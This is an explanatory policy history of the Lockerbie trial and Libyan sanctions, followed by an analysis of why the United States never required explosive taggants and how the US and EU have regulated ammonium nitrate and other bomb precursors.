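By 1998 the sanctions were losing support. That June the Organization of African Unity decided that its members would stop observing the flight ban in September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a third country. Robert Black, a Scottish law professor, had promoted a version of the third-country trial since 1994.

Britain and the United States offered such a trial on 24 August 1998, and the Security Council endorsed the offer three days later in Resolution 1192. South African and Saudi mediators helped persuade Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader, to accept. Libya handed over both men on 5 April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions the same day.

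The court sat at Camp Zeist, a former air base near Utrecht, under a treaty between Britain and the Netherlands. It followed Scottish procedure, except that three judges replaced the jury. Libya had given up its claim to try the men itself, and Britain and the United States had accepted a trial outside their own territory but kept Scottish law, Scottish judges and a Scottish prison for anyone convicted.

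The trial opened in May 2000. On 31 January 2001 the judges unanimously convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. They sentenced Megrahi to life imprisonment. States had agreed to mark plastic explosives almost ten years earlier, without waiting for a verdict.

### Disputes over the verdict

The case against Megrahi was circumstantial. The judges relied on the clothes from Malta, the timer, his links with Mebo, and his trip to Malta under a false name the day before the bombing. The prosecution did not explain how anyone got the suitcase past security at Malta's airport, which the judges acknowledged was a major difficulty. They also found the prosecution's main inside witness, a Libyan informant for the CIA, largely unreliable.

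Gauci's identification of Megrahi was weak. He had first described a buyer of about fifty who was at least six feet tall, but Megrahi was 36 and roughly five feet eight. Gauci had also seen Megrahi's picture in a magazine before he picked him out of a line-up in 1999. At the line-up, he said only that Megrahi looked somewhat like the customer. The judges accepted this as evidence of a resemblance, which they considered more believable than certainty after so many years.

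The date of the sale mattered just as much. The judges settled on 7 December 1988, when Megrahi was in Malta, partly because of Gauci's memory of the weather. The Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to court, reviewed the case for more than three years. In 2007 it reported new evidence about when the local Christmas lights went on, which suggested an earlier sale. No trial evidence placed Megrahi in Malta on the earlier date. The prosecution had also failed to disclose material about Gauci's interest in a reward. The United States later paid him one, reportedly about $2 million.

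Some critics allege that someone planted the timer fragment, but the Commission found no basis for claims that officials had fabricated evidence. A technical objection is harder to dismiss. Tests for Megrahi's lawyers found a coating of pure tin on the fragment, whereas the boards in the timers sold to Libya had a coating of tin and lead. The heat of the explosion might have driven off the lead, but the defence's experts rejected that explanation. The Commission examined the point again before its second referral in 2020 and did not make it a ground of appeal.

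The courts have upheld the conviction twice. Megrahi lost his first appeal in March 2002. He dropped his second in August 2009, two days before the Scottish government released him because he had terminal cancer, and he died in Libya in 2012. His family brought a third appeal, which five judges rejected in January 2021. They held that the trial court was entitled to convict on the evidence as a whole, and that the undisclosed material would not have changed the result. But an appeal court decides only whether a reasonable court could have reached the verdict, not who bombed the aircraft. The judgment is therefore a better answer to the claim that the verdict was unreasonable than to the doubts about the timer, which the judges were not asked to resolve.

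### Acceptance of responsibility and the effect of sanctions

In August 2003 Libya wrote to the Security Council that it accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials, but it did not expressly admit ordering the attack. Prime Minister Shukri Ghanem told the BBC in February 2004 that Libya had paid to buy peace, and his government disowned the remark within a day.

The Straits Times' *US trial of alleged Lockerbie bomb-maker may begin in January* puts the compensation at $2.7 billion, or $10 million for each of the 270 victims. Libya made payment of the first 40 per cent conditional on the end of UN sanctions, another 40 per cent on the end of American sanctions, and the rest on its removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. This gave the families' lawyers a financial reason to want the sanctions lifted. The UN Security Council ended its sanctions on 12 September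 2003, with the United States and France abstaining.

UN sanctions probably deserve much of the credit for the surrender of the suspects. Libya refused to send them abroad in early 1992 but did so in 1999 in direct exchange for the suspension of sanctions. In Resolution 883, the Security Council had promised to consider suspension once the suspects appeared for trial and Libya had satisfied the French courts, so Gaddafi knew roughly what he would get. But pressure alone was not enough, because he conceded only after the United States and Britain had agreed to move the trial. They agreed partly because African governments were about to defy the flight ban.

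It is much harder to say whether sanctions stopped Libya from supporting terrorism. Attacks linked to Libya became rarer in the 1990s, but Libya had also lost its Soviet ally, and public accusations may have made further attacks riskier even without an embargo. The results of earlier American pressure give little reason to think sanctions worked. The United States had imposed its own economic sanctions before it bombed Libya in April 1986, yet if the Scottish verdict is right, Libyan agents destroyed Pan Am 103 less than three years after the bombing.

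The sanctions did not get Libya to disclose all it knew. No other Lockerbie suspect came before a court while Gaddafi was in power. The French obtained even less than the Scots, since a Paris court had to convict six Libyans in their absence for the UTA bombing.

### The American case against Mas'ud

Gaddafi's fall in 2011 opened another line of investigation. The United States charged Abu Agila Mohammad Mas'ud Kheir Al-Marimi in 2020 and took him into custody in 2022. Prosecutors allege that he was a Libyan intelligence operative who built the bomb, and that he and others acted on Gaddafi's orders. He has pleaded not guilty. The government in Tripoli helped to hand him over, and the transfer caused a dispute in Libya, where the law still barred the extradition of citizens. Libya had relied on that bar at the International Court of Justice in 1992.

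A central dispute concerns a confession that Mas'ud allegedly made in a Libyan prison in 2012. *Lockerbie bombing suspect's confession hangs in the balance amid claims of duress* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Libyan investigator who questioned him testified in Washington in February 2026. The investigator, known in court only as Jamal, said Mas'ud had told him about delivering the suitcase at Malta's airport and later hearing that the aircraft had exploded. Jamal had tried to record the interview on an old phone but lost the data, so the prosecution relies on his notes.

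Mas'ud says that three masked men beat him and forced a script on him. Prosecutors answer that Jamal saw no injuries and that Mas'ud did not behave like someone who had just been assaulted or threatened. Neither point rules out an earlier threat, and Mas'ud had reason to fear his captors, who were enemies of his former government.

Judge Dabney Friedrich heard the testimony to decide whether prosecutors could use the alleged confession at the trial. If jurors hear and believe the confession, it could provide a participant's account of how the suitcase reached the airport in Malta, which the prosecution at Camp Zeist lacked. That account would not depend on Gauci's memory. An acquittal would not overturn Megrahi's conviction, because it would show only that the jury had reasonable doubts about Mas'ud's guilt.

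Two days before jury selection was due to begin on 26 August 2026, Judge Friedrich postponed the trial because of new evidence, according to CBS News' *Judge postpones U.S. trial for Libyan man accused in deadly 1988 Lockerbie* (2026). Arab News' *Lockerbie families face another agonizing wait as final suspect’s trial is delayed* (2026) reports that neither side had known of this evidence until the previous Friday. KSL, an American news site, reported that Friedrich also cited evidence in other countries and the defence's need to decide how to respond.

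The court has not made the new evidence public. At a hearing on 15 September, Friedrich and the lawyers avoided describing it, according to Kunzelman (2026), in *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man charged in 1988*. Mas'ud's lawyer said the defence would need to question new witnesses and call more experts. Friedrich was then considering 19 January 2027 to start jury selection, but wanted to check first that enough potential jurors would be available. She expects the trial to last about two months. Mas'ud, who is in his mid-seventies, faces up to life in prison if convicted.

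## Why the United States did not require taggants in gunpowder and commercial explosives

The Lockerbie investigators traced the bomb using scorched clothing and a fragment of circuit board. Identification taggants are meant to make such tracing routine by putting the maker's code into the explosive. American companies tried them in commercial explosives from 1977 to 1979, and Switzerland required them in 1980. The United States has never required them, although it joined the 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives with detection agents.

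### How a taggant carries a code through an explosion

The best-tested taggant is a plastic chip about a millimetre across, which 3M developed in the 1970s and Microtrace later made. It has up to ten thin coloured layers, and the order of the colours is the code. Six coded layers in seven colours would allow 7 × 6⁵, or 54,432, codes if neighbouring layers always differed. One layer responds to a magnet and another glows under ultraviolet light, which helps investigators find the chips.

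Manufacturers stir the taggant chips into the explosive as they mix it. Swiss makers use 0.025 per cent by weight in dynamite, or about 750 chips in each pound. Many break up in the blast, but others survive because the extreme heat is so brief.

Members of the National Research Council committee visited the Swiss police laboratory in 1997 and described how it recovers them:

1. Staff collect debris within three to five metres of the crater's centre, because the low pressure behind the blast sucks light material back there.
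2. They sieve the debris into four sizes and pass a magnet over the finest.
3. They put the magnetic material into a zinc chloride solution dense enough for the chips to float.
4. They read the colours under a microscope and look up the code in the manufacturer's records.

If the laboratory finds fewer than ten chips, it concludes that the explosive was untagged.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), a report for the US Senate, the list of last legal buyers for a batch of commercial explosives would usually be short, with about a hundred names at worst. But a 2,000-pound batch of gunpowder could reach more than a thousand customers, many of whom buy a pound at a time.

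### The American pilot

Since 1971 American manufacturers have had to print their name and the place, date and shift of production on every package of explosives. This helps police trace a stolen stick of dynamite or an unexploded bomb, but an explosion usually destroys the wrapper. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), then part of the Treasury, wanted a code that would survive the blast. In 1976 it chose the Aerospace Corporation to run a trial.

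Four manufacturers (Atlas, DuPont, Hercules and Independent) added the 3M chip to dynamite, water gels and similar products, which miners and blasters used in their normal work. The National Research Council puts the quantity of tagged explosives at more than 6 million pounds, while ATF's 1997 *Progress Report* gives about 7.5 million.

The taggant trial helped in one criminal case. In 1979 a truck bomb in Baltimore killed the driver, and investigators recovered taggants from the debris. They traced the explosive and found that their suspect had bought the same type from a dealer in West Virginia. A court sentenced him to 30 years. The federal prosecutor wrote that the case succeeded "largely because of the discovery of taggants at the crime scene". The National Research Council noted in 1998 that people still disputed how much the taggants had contributed. ATF already had a suspect when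 it traced the explosive, so the taggants seem to have confirmed an existing lead.

In July 1979 an explosion hit a plant in Arkansas owned by Goex, another manufacturer. Goex claimed that taggants in boosters it was reprocessing had caused the explosion. The parties settled the resulting lawsuit out of court, and nobody established whether taggants were present. The four companies in the taggant trial withdrew, citing the explosion and laboratory tests that suggested taggants could make some products unstable.

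### The 1980 assessment and the end of funding

Senate bill S. 333 would have required identification taggants and detection agents in "any explosive material". The Senate asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether taggants worked, were safe and were worth the cost.

The Office found no sign that taggants made dynamites, gels, slurries, emulsions or black powder less safe. However, the taggants reacted with one brand of smokeless powder and with Composition B, a booster explosive used to set off larger charges. Both tests used high temperatures and a mixture that was half taggant, a thousand times the planned concentration. ATF's contractor argued that the reactions did not demonstrate a hazard. But such tests are standard in the industry, because a mixing error can leave a clump of additive and ammunition may sit on a shelf for decades. The Office concluded that manufacturers should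 not tag either product until the problem was solved.

To test whether the chips could be recovered after an explosion, the Office had five vehicles blown up. Nobody spotted any chips at the scene, but technicians recovered more than 20 from each vehicle through laboratory work, even after a petrol fire.

The cost depended mainly on whether the programme included blasting agents, the cheap bulk explosives that made up about 3.4 billion of the 4 billion pounds of explosives used each year. Most are ANFO, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil. Without blasting agents, the programme would cost about $45 million a year for both types of additive, including detection equipment. It would add about 12 per cent to the price of the more sensitive explosives and just under 8 per cent to that of gunpowder. Tagging blasting agents as well, with smaller batches and more detectors, would cost $268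 million. The industry assumed that the legislation covered ANFO, while ATF planned to leave it out, which explains much of the gap between their estimates.

The Office expected taggants to help the police against most bombers but could not say how many cases they would solve. Everyone agreed that a skilled bomber could avoid taggants by stealing untagged explosives, making his own or using ANFO. Explosives experts expected bombers to do this, but police and terrorism specialists thought most would not bother. The Office agreed with the police and terrorism specialists, pointing out that airport screening had stopped armed hijackings even though people could imagine ways around it. It also warned that a programme that left out gunpowder would have limited value, because criminals could easily switch to pipe bombs.

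The Office offered Congress three options: pass a law that would take effect once testing was complete, continue the research and decide later, or drop taggants. In October 1980 a House appropriations subcommittee voted to bar ATF from spending more on them. Congress repeated the ban in some later budgets up to 1993, and ATF spent nothing on taggants between 1979 and 1996.

The unanswered safety questions justified not requiring taggants in 1980, but they didn't justify stopping the research, which was the only way to answer them. When Congress returned to the subject in 1996, ATF reported that the main questions from 1980 were still open.

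### The Swiss rule

Switzerland had suffered several terrorist attacks, and other European countries complained that its explosives were too easy to get. A new Swiss explosives law took effect in July 1980. It required buyers to take a course, pass an examination and obtain a licence, and everyone who stored explosives had to lock them up. Manufacturers and importers had to tag explosives made for blasting.

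At first each product and batch needed its own code. Manufacturers made so many mistakes that after two years the authorities let each company use one code for everything it made, provided it changed the code every six months, or sooner if output reached a set tonnage. One code can therefore cover more than 50 products that go to as many as 300 distributors and users. The code reliably identifies the manufacturer and the approximate production date, but often not the buyer.

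Swiss manufacturers told ATF that taggants added 4 to 7 cents a pound to their costs. No accident has been linked to the taggants. The lack of accidents is useful evidence of safety for the products concerned, but Switzerland makes a much narrower range of explosives than the United States and does not make the boosters that caused concern in 1980.

Switzerland adopted taggants, but its law exempts military explosives and gunpowder for shooting, and gunpowder is the material most relevant to the American problem. Swiss police told visitors from the National Research Council that they did not want taggants in shooting powder, mainly for technical reasons, although pipe bombs were a significant problem.

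### Do the Swiss figures show an effect?

From 1984 to 1994 Switzerland recorded 254 bombings, and investigators recovered taggants in 63 of them:

| | Bombings | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taggants recovered | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| No taggants recovered | 191 | 31 | 16% |

If police had solved the tagged cases at the lower rate, they would have solved about 10 instead of 28. Even if taggants account for the whole difference, they helped police solve about 18 more cases in a decade, or 7 per cent of all bombings.

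The gap is too large to be chance if the cases were independent, but one serial offender can account for several cases, so a single arrest may clear them all. The two groups also differed in other ways. Untagged bombs included home-made mixtures, fireworks, military explosives and foreign material, which would be harder to trace even if no explosives contained taggants. Swiss officials also told ATF that they did not always look for taggants. Laboratory staff did ask to attend large bombings, so taggants were probably found more often in cases that got more attention.

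The type of crime may matter most. The National Research Council reports 187 incidents with improvised devices and 71 safe-breakings in the same period. It says that the solved cases with taggants comprised 23 incidents with devices and 31 safe-breakings, a total of 54, which cannot be right if only 28 tagged cases were solved. But its table gives 54 as the total for all solved cases (the rows add up to 59). If the breakdown refers to all solved cases, police solved 44 per cent of safe-breakings and only 12 per cent of incidents with devices.

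These rates are very close to those for tagged and untagged explosives. Safe-breakers may well have preferred commercial explosives, which contained taggants, while people who blew up letterboxes used untagged gunpowder and fireworks. The apparent effect of taggants could then be mostly a difference between two kinds of criminal. The figures are too inconsistent to prove this, but they make the simple comparison poor evidence that taggants work.

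Swiss officials told ATF there was no causal link between taggants and the prosecution rate, and estimated that taggants had served as evidence in about 15 prosecutions since 1980. A federal police spokesman quoted in swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest* said that taggants could not identify a perpetrator alone but were "an important part of the mosaic of police work". Taggants seem most useful for linking bombings by the same person and tracing stolen stock. Explosives thefts fell sharply after 1980, but officials credited the rules on storing explosives.

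### Oklahoma City and the act of 1996

On 19 April 1995, a truck bomb made with ammonium nitrate destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. The Clinton administration asked Congress to act on taggants. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the Treasury to study taggants and allowed it to propose a rule only if the study reached certain findings. The act excluded black and smokeless powder from the study.

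ATF's figures for the United States show how much this left out:

| Main filler | Bombings and attempts, 1976–1995 | Deaths, 1979–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Black or smokeless powder | 8,463 | 140 |
| Dynamite and water gels | 1,791 | 95 |
| Blasting agents | 161 | 175, of which 168 at Oklahoma City |
| C-4 (a plastic explosive) and TNT | 55 | 4 |

Investigators identified powder far more often than any other explosive filler. By 1991–1995, powder accounted for 22 per cent of incidents, and dynamite and water gels for only 1 per cent. A study that excluded powder could provide little information about most of the pipe bombs that American police faced.

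Supporters of taggants argued that bombings are unusually hard to solve because the bomb destroys much of the evidence. They could point to Baltimore and the Swiss record. They could also argue that taggants might deter some bombers by making them afraid of leaving a trail, which is plausible, but the National Research Council knew of no evidence for it.

In 1997 the National Academies summarized the objections to taggants it had heard. The National Rifle Association (NRA) was concerned about safety, cost and damage to firearms, and doubted that taggants would help the police. The NRA wanted an independent assessment and preferred technology that prevents bombings. The sporting arms manufacturers' association added that taggants might affect how ammunition performs.

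These groups were right that taggants posed technical problems in gunpowder. Makers blend several batches until the powder burns consistently, because people who load their own cartridges can adjust only the amount of powder. Blending would mix the taggants' codes, so some makers would have to add taggants at a different stage. The 1980 tests had also found that taggants reacted with one smokeless powder. But black powder had passed the same tests, and both problems were reasons to study powder rather than exclude it.

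Explosives manufacturers opposed identification taggants on similar grounds. The mining industry, which used about 90 per cent of commercial explosives, worried that taggants would contaminate its products. For example, chips in explosives used to quarry gypsum could end up in wallboard, and investigators of a bombed building might then find codes unrelated to the bomb. Police opinion also varied. Two members of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's bomb squad said that taggants could be another useful tool but would do nothing about explosives already in private hands, and they strongly preferred finding bombs before they exploded.

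In July 1996 a pipe bomb filled with smokeless powder exploded at the Atlanta Olympics. That September Congress funded the Treasury study and ordered a separate one on gunpowder. The National Research Council published reports on both subjects in 1998.

### The 1998 reports and the price of blasting

The first report found that manufacturers could usefully tag some explosives, but that no known taggant met all the requirements for general use. Swiss experience with taggants did not show whether a requirement would work in the United States, because American industry used several hundred times as much explosive in a wider range of products. The Council recommended more research and said that the government could reconsider requiring taggants if the threat grew.

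The case for taggants was weak for the Oklahoma City bombing. ANFO can be made from farm fertilizer, which neither Switzerland's rules nor the main American plans covered. Taggant chips in the booster might have survived in the debris of such a large bomb, but nobody had tested this. In May 1998, ATF blew up a truck containing a ton of tagged ANFO in Israel. High winds delayed the search until the next day, when staff recovered nine chips from about 50 pounds of debris, one fewer than the Swiss laboratory requires.

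The Council's figures for detection agents show why scale matters. Americans used about 5 billion pounds of commercial explosives a year, most of which cost $0.10 to $0.15 a pound. The National Research Council expected that adding DMNB, the agent the United States had chosen for plastic explosives, would cost at least $0.02 to $0.20 a pound, depending on the concentration:

| DMNB by weight | Cost per pound | Cost for 5 billion pounds | Increase in a price of $0.10–0.15 |
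|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.02 | $100 million a year | 13–20% |
| 1% | $0.20 | $1 billion a year | 133–200% |

At those prices, the explosives would be worth $500 million to $750 million. At 1 per cent, the marking convention's current minimum, the additive would cost more than the explosives. Adding identification taggants to all the explosives would cost less, about $200 million to $350 million a year at the Swiss cost of 4 to 7 cents a pound, though American manufacturers might have paid more or less.

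The Council's second report, on black and smokeless powder, also advised against requiring detection agents or identification taggants at the existing level of threat and recommended research in case the threat grew. Later in 1998, ATF agreed that a decision on identification taggants in commercial explosives would be premature.

The United States still does not require identification taggants in commercial explosives or gunpowder, but it has tightened control over who can buy commercial explosives. Under the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, anyone who acquires them needs a federal licence or permit. Before that, a person who bought and used them within one state often needed only to fill in a form. ATF and the National Research Council had both recommended stricter federal control of buyers, and the explosives makers' association had supported national licensing while opposing taggants. The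 law still exempts smokeless powder for small-arms ammunition and up to 50 pounds of black powder for use in antique firearms.

### Plastic explosives and gunpowder compared

The cost of treating 5 billion pounds of blasting agents explains why neither kind of additive was required in them, but cost does not explain the decision on gunpowder, because far less of it would have needed taggants. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that about 5 million pounds of smokeless powder and 400,000 pounds of black powder a year went to people who loaded their own ammunition or used muzzle-loading guns. The rest went into factory-made ammunition, fuses and other finished products, which the 1980 bill would not have required manufacturers to tag.

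| | Plastic explosives | Gunpowder sold loose |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Small compared with blasting agents | About 5.4 million pounds a year in the United States around 1980 |
| Price | High enough to absorb a detection agent | High enough to limit the estimated increase to under 8% |
| Makers | Few factories, in 25 declared producer states | Few large American makers |
| Main users | Armed forces and some commercial blasters | Large numbers of hunters and sport shooters |
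| Organized opposition | Little from American industry | The NRA and sporting arms manufacturers |
| Substitutes for a bomber | Old or foreign unmarked stock, home-made explosives | Old untagged powder, fireworks powder, chemicals |

Volume, price and the number of makers therefore do little to explain why a binding rule covered plastic explosives but not gunpowder. The availability of substitutes does not clearly explain the difference either, since bombers could find alternatives to both.

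Plastic explosives and gunpowder differed much more in who used them. Governments were the main customers for plastic explosives, so they could largely impose the rule on themselves and give their armed forces a long transition. The American associations of explosives makers, blasting engineers and mining companies all endorsed detection agents in plastic explosives. Gunpowder belonged to private owners, who had a powerful lobby and saw little benefit in a code that might lead police to them.

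Additives for detection and additives for tracing also required different systems. Detection required detectors, which airports already had a reason to buy, whereas tracing gunpowder would have required gun shops across the country to record purchases by the pound. Even with those records, a trace might have produced a thousand names. The gun lobby's opposition was probably important, but taggants were also unusually awkward to use in gunpowder, and their benefits were uncertain.

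The United States did not require taggants in gunpowder even though, by American figures, gunpowder killed 140 people between 1979 and 1995, while C-4 and TNT killed 4. These figures exclude the 270 people killed at Lockerbie by a small amount of plastic explosive. Gunpowder usually killed one or two people at a time. Local police investigated these deaths, which put no foreign government under pressure to negotiate.

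## Controls on fertilizer and other bomb precursors since 1995

The main charge in the Oklahoma City bomb was made with ammonium nitrate, which is used as a nitrogen fertilizer and in blasting agents. Terry Nichols, who helped prepare the bomb, bought it in sacks from a farm cooperative in Kansas under a false name, and no law required the seller to check his identity.

In its 1998 report, the National Research Council ranked common explosive chemicals by how easy they were to get and use, what they cost and how often bombers had used them. Ammonium nitrate was by far the most obvious choice for a large bomb. It was also the hardest to control, because manufacturers made it in enormous quantities and sold it through a complicated network of dealers to farms, mines and explosives makers.

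### Attempts to make fertilizer inert

In principle, manufacturers could mix an additive into the fertilizer to stop it from exploding. Congressional hearings after the Oklahoma City bombing covered a 1968 patent by Samuel Porter, who claimed that an additive at 5 to 10 per cent would do this. But Porter had tested only small charges, and in 1995 researchers found that larger ones still detonated.

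The Council found no additive that reliably worked at concentrations up to about 20 per cent. Higher concentrations might cost too much and make the product a poor fertilizer. Nobody had properly studied what the proposed additives would do to crops or farmers' costs, and there was no widely accepted test for whether a truckload would explode. The Council therefore advised against requiring additives in bulk fertilizer and recommended research and a standard test.

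Northern Ireland had already tried both restrictions and dilution. Between 1972 and 1981 the authorities issued orders controlling ammonium nitrate, sodium chlorate and five other chemicals, and suppliers diluted fertilizer with limestone. The growing list suggests that the authorities were adding chemicals as bombers switched to them. The IRA continued to make very large fertilizer bombs and used them in the City of London in 1992 and 1993 and in Manchester in 1996. After discussing this record with British police, the Council concluded that bombers had always found ways to defeat inerting.

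The Northern Irish controls may still have slowed the IRA and made its bombs more laborious to produce. The IRA had years to experiment and members to do the work, whereas a lone bomber might have given up. The record is therefore stronger evidence against relying on diluting fertilizer to stop an organized group than against any effort to make fertilizer harder to misuse.

### Sales controls for three levels of threat

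The Council also considered whom sellers should be allowed to supply. It chose nine chemicals for possible control, including ammonium nitrate, and matched the controls to the threat:

| Threat | Bulk nitrate fertilizer | Packaged ammonium nitrate fertilizer in shops | The other eight chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1998 | A stronger voluntary programme | Sell only mixtures that cannot detonate, or check identity and keep records | No new controls |
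| Increased | Check identity and keep records | No further change | Check identity and keep records for large quantities |
| Greatly increased | Licences for sellers and permits for buyers, if the fertilizer can detonate | Sell only mixtures that cannot detonate, or require licences and permits | Licences and permits, or a ban in some markets |

In 1995, the fertilizer industry and ATF started "Be Aware for America", a voluntary programme to alert dealers to suspicious buyers. The Council called it a positive step but said it needed to be carried out more rigorously and with closer contact with the police.

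It left policymakers to decide when the threat had risen. It also concluded that regulating precursors would bring no substantial benefit while finished explosives remained easy to buy. Congress largely addressed that objection in the Safe Explosives Act of 2002. By then the September 11 attacks had surely raised the assessed threat, yet Congress did not order controls on ammonium nitrate sales for another five years.

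### The American rule on ammonium nitrate

In December 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate the sale and transfer of ammonium nitrate. DHS missed its 2008 deadline for a final rule and published only an advance notice that year, according to MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011). One concern was that some farmers lacked the computers or skills to meet the reporting requirements.

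A full proposal followed in August 2011 with DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS now responsible, describes how it would work in CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*:

1. Buyers and sellers apply for a registration number.
2. The government checks each applicant against its terrorist watchlist.
3. At the sale, the buyer shows a valid number and photo identification, or proves that he is acting for a registered person. The seller must refuse anyone else.
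4. The seller keeps a record for two years and reports any theft or loss.

The watchlist check would probably not have stopped Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, who was a decorated veteran with no criminal record. The identity check might have helped more, since his accomplice Terry Nichols would have needed a convincing false document and the sale would have left a record.

In 2015, DHS was still reviewing the comments on its proposal, according to Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015). Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, thought so much time had passed that DHS needed to consult the market again. In 2019, CISA invited comments on a technical assessment by Sandia National Laboratories. A DHS agenda from February 2024 still listed the rule at the proposal stage.

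DHS moved the rule to its list of long-term actions in its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025), published that September. It planned a supplementary proposal but gave no date. DHS would normally have to take comments on that proposal before issuing a final rule, so the registration system is very unlikely to have been in force in late 2026, almost nineteen years after Congress ordered it.

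The number of buyers to register and vet probably explains some of the delay, and a mistake could have left a farmer without fertilizer at planting time. There was also little new pressure to finish, because the United States had not had a fertilizer bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City since 1995.

### The end of the chemical-facility programme

In 2007, DHS began regulating facilities that held dangerous chemicals under its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The standards covered more than 300 chemicals, including ammonium nitrate in explosive form. But they did not control sales or transfers, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008). A company that secured its stock properly could therefore still sell it to a bomber.

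By 2023 CISA had classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk under the programme, according to *Chemical Security* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. These sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and officials were supposed to inspect them every two years. Inspectors found unmonitored intrusion alarms, poor controls over mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks.

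CFATS also depended on companies to report what they held. A fertilizer depot in West, Texas, had not reported its ammonium nitrate to DHS before the stock exploded in April 2013 and killed 15 people.

The law behind CFATS expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). Companies had not lobbied for the lapse, and the industry was worried about it. Because CFATS needed regular renewal, one opponent could end it through delay, even though it had far more support than taggants ever had.

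The programme had not resumed when GAO reported on 8 September 2026. CISA's active chemical security staff had fallen from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency had stopped most site assessments under ChemLock, its voluntary alternative to the programme. Site owners now decide for themselves what security they need.

Chemical facilities can no longer have people checked against the terrorist watchlist, and they cannot do this themselves because only the government can search the list. CISA had vetted about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas and found 13 on the list, or about one in 38,000. It spent roughly $500,000 a year on the checks for about eight years, or around $300,000 per match, not counting the companies' costs. A match does not prove that someone planned an attack, and GAO does not report what happened to the 13. The checks may also have deterred others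 from applying for these jobs.

GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to vet staff voluntarily. DHS rejected the recommendation, noting that the legal framework for CFATS had expired. There is little evidence on whether ending the programme has made an attack more likely. CISA has not assessed the effects, and GAO found that the old inspection data were no longer reliable enough to analyse.

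### Restricted and reportable chemicals in Europe

The European Union began joint work on precursors in 2008, two years after British police uncovered a plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives. It adopted Regulation 98/2013 in January 2013 and applied it from September 2014. A stricter law, Regulation 2019/1148, replaced it in February 2021.

Both regulations divide the listed chemicals into two groups, restricted and reportable. Private individuals may not buy, bring in, possess or use a restricted chemical above a set concentration unless their country offers licences and grants them one. They can buy a reportable chemical without a licence, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases. Professional users can still buy chemicals in either group.

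Anyone can buy a weak solution of hydrogen peroxide, one of the restricted chemicals, but a private buyer needs a licence for concentrations above 12 per cent. Under the 2019 regulation, no country may license private buyers for more than 35 per cent. The authorities consider why applicants need the chemical, whether a safer product would do, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. A licence can last at most three years. Countries can also choose not to issue licences at all.

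The 2013 regulation let governments choose a weaker system for some restricted chemicals, in which the seller only recorded the buyer's identity. The 2019 regulation ended this option. It also requires sellers of restricted chemicals to check a professional customer's identity, trade and intended use, and to keep the information for 18 months.

A transaction may be suspicious if, for example, the customer cannot explain what the chemical is for, orders an unusual quantity or combination, or refuses to show identification. A seller who has reasonable grounds for suspicion must report the sale or attempted sale to a national contact point within 24 hours. Sellers must also report significant losses and thefts. Online marketplaces must also help detect suspicious transactions.

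The EU at first controlled ammonium nitrate separately, through its general chemicals law. From June 2010 that law barred most sales to private individuals of products with 16 per cent or more nitrogen from ammonium nitrate. The 2013 regulation listed ammonium nitrate only as reportable, and the 2019 regulation restricted it, with no licences for private buyers. Farmers, including part-time farmers with little land, count as professional users.

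This exemption may help explain why the EU passed a rule and the United States did not. Few private gardeners need strong ammonium nitrate, so banning sales to them caused little disruption and left the main customers largely unaffected. The American proposal would have required those customers to register.

But anyone who can pass as a farmer can exploit the exemption. Anders Behring Breivik rented a farm in Norway and bought fertilizer through ordinary agricultural channels before he bombed government offices in Oslo in July 2011, killing eight people. He then killed 69 others in a shooting on the island of Utøya. A seller who had checked his identity and trade would have found that his name and farm were genuine.

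The European Commission reported in 2017 that the first regulation had helped reduce the supply of precursors to the public and had led to more reports of suspicious transactions. The increase in reports shows that sellers were paying attention, but it does not measure whether fewer people made bombs. Attackers in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 all used home-made explosives based on chemicals that the regulation already covered. The Manchester bomber's brother had persuaded acquaintances to order some of the chemicals online. Determined people could therefore get around the rules, though an unknown number of others may have failed or given up.

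### The American comparison of 2018

The National Academies compared options for controlling bomb precursors in a study for DHS, *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals*, released in November 2017 and published as a book in 2018. The committee sorted 28 chemicals into three priority groups. After tracing their supply chains, it judged that retail sales, especially online, most needed attention because federal programmes already covered many factories and large stores.

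It compared three main ways to control sales to private buyers. A ban would do most to limit legal access, but would hurt people who use the chemical for ordinary purposes. Licensing would let some of them keep buying it, but would require applications and a government office to process them. A registry, which records purchases without requiring prior permission, would burden buyers least and help mainly with investigations. Governments could add staff training, voluntary reporting and other measures to any of these.

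The committee did not choose among the options because it lacked good estimates of how many attacks each would prevent. It asked DHS for a fuller analysis of specific proposals. It also recommended more attention to online sales, more training for sellers and consistent rules for exploding-target kits. The 2011 American proposal would have required both advance permission and purchase records, but only for ammonium nitrate. The Europeans had covered many more chemicals while requiring less of professional buyers.

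### Customs cooperation without a treaty

National controls are also weak when a neighboring country allows the same chemical. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertilizer in 2010 because it was the chemical most often used in bombs against American soldiers there. Smugglers kept bringing the fertilizer in from Pakistan, where farmers could buy it legally.

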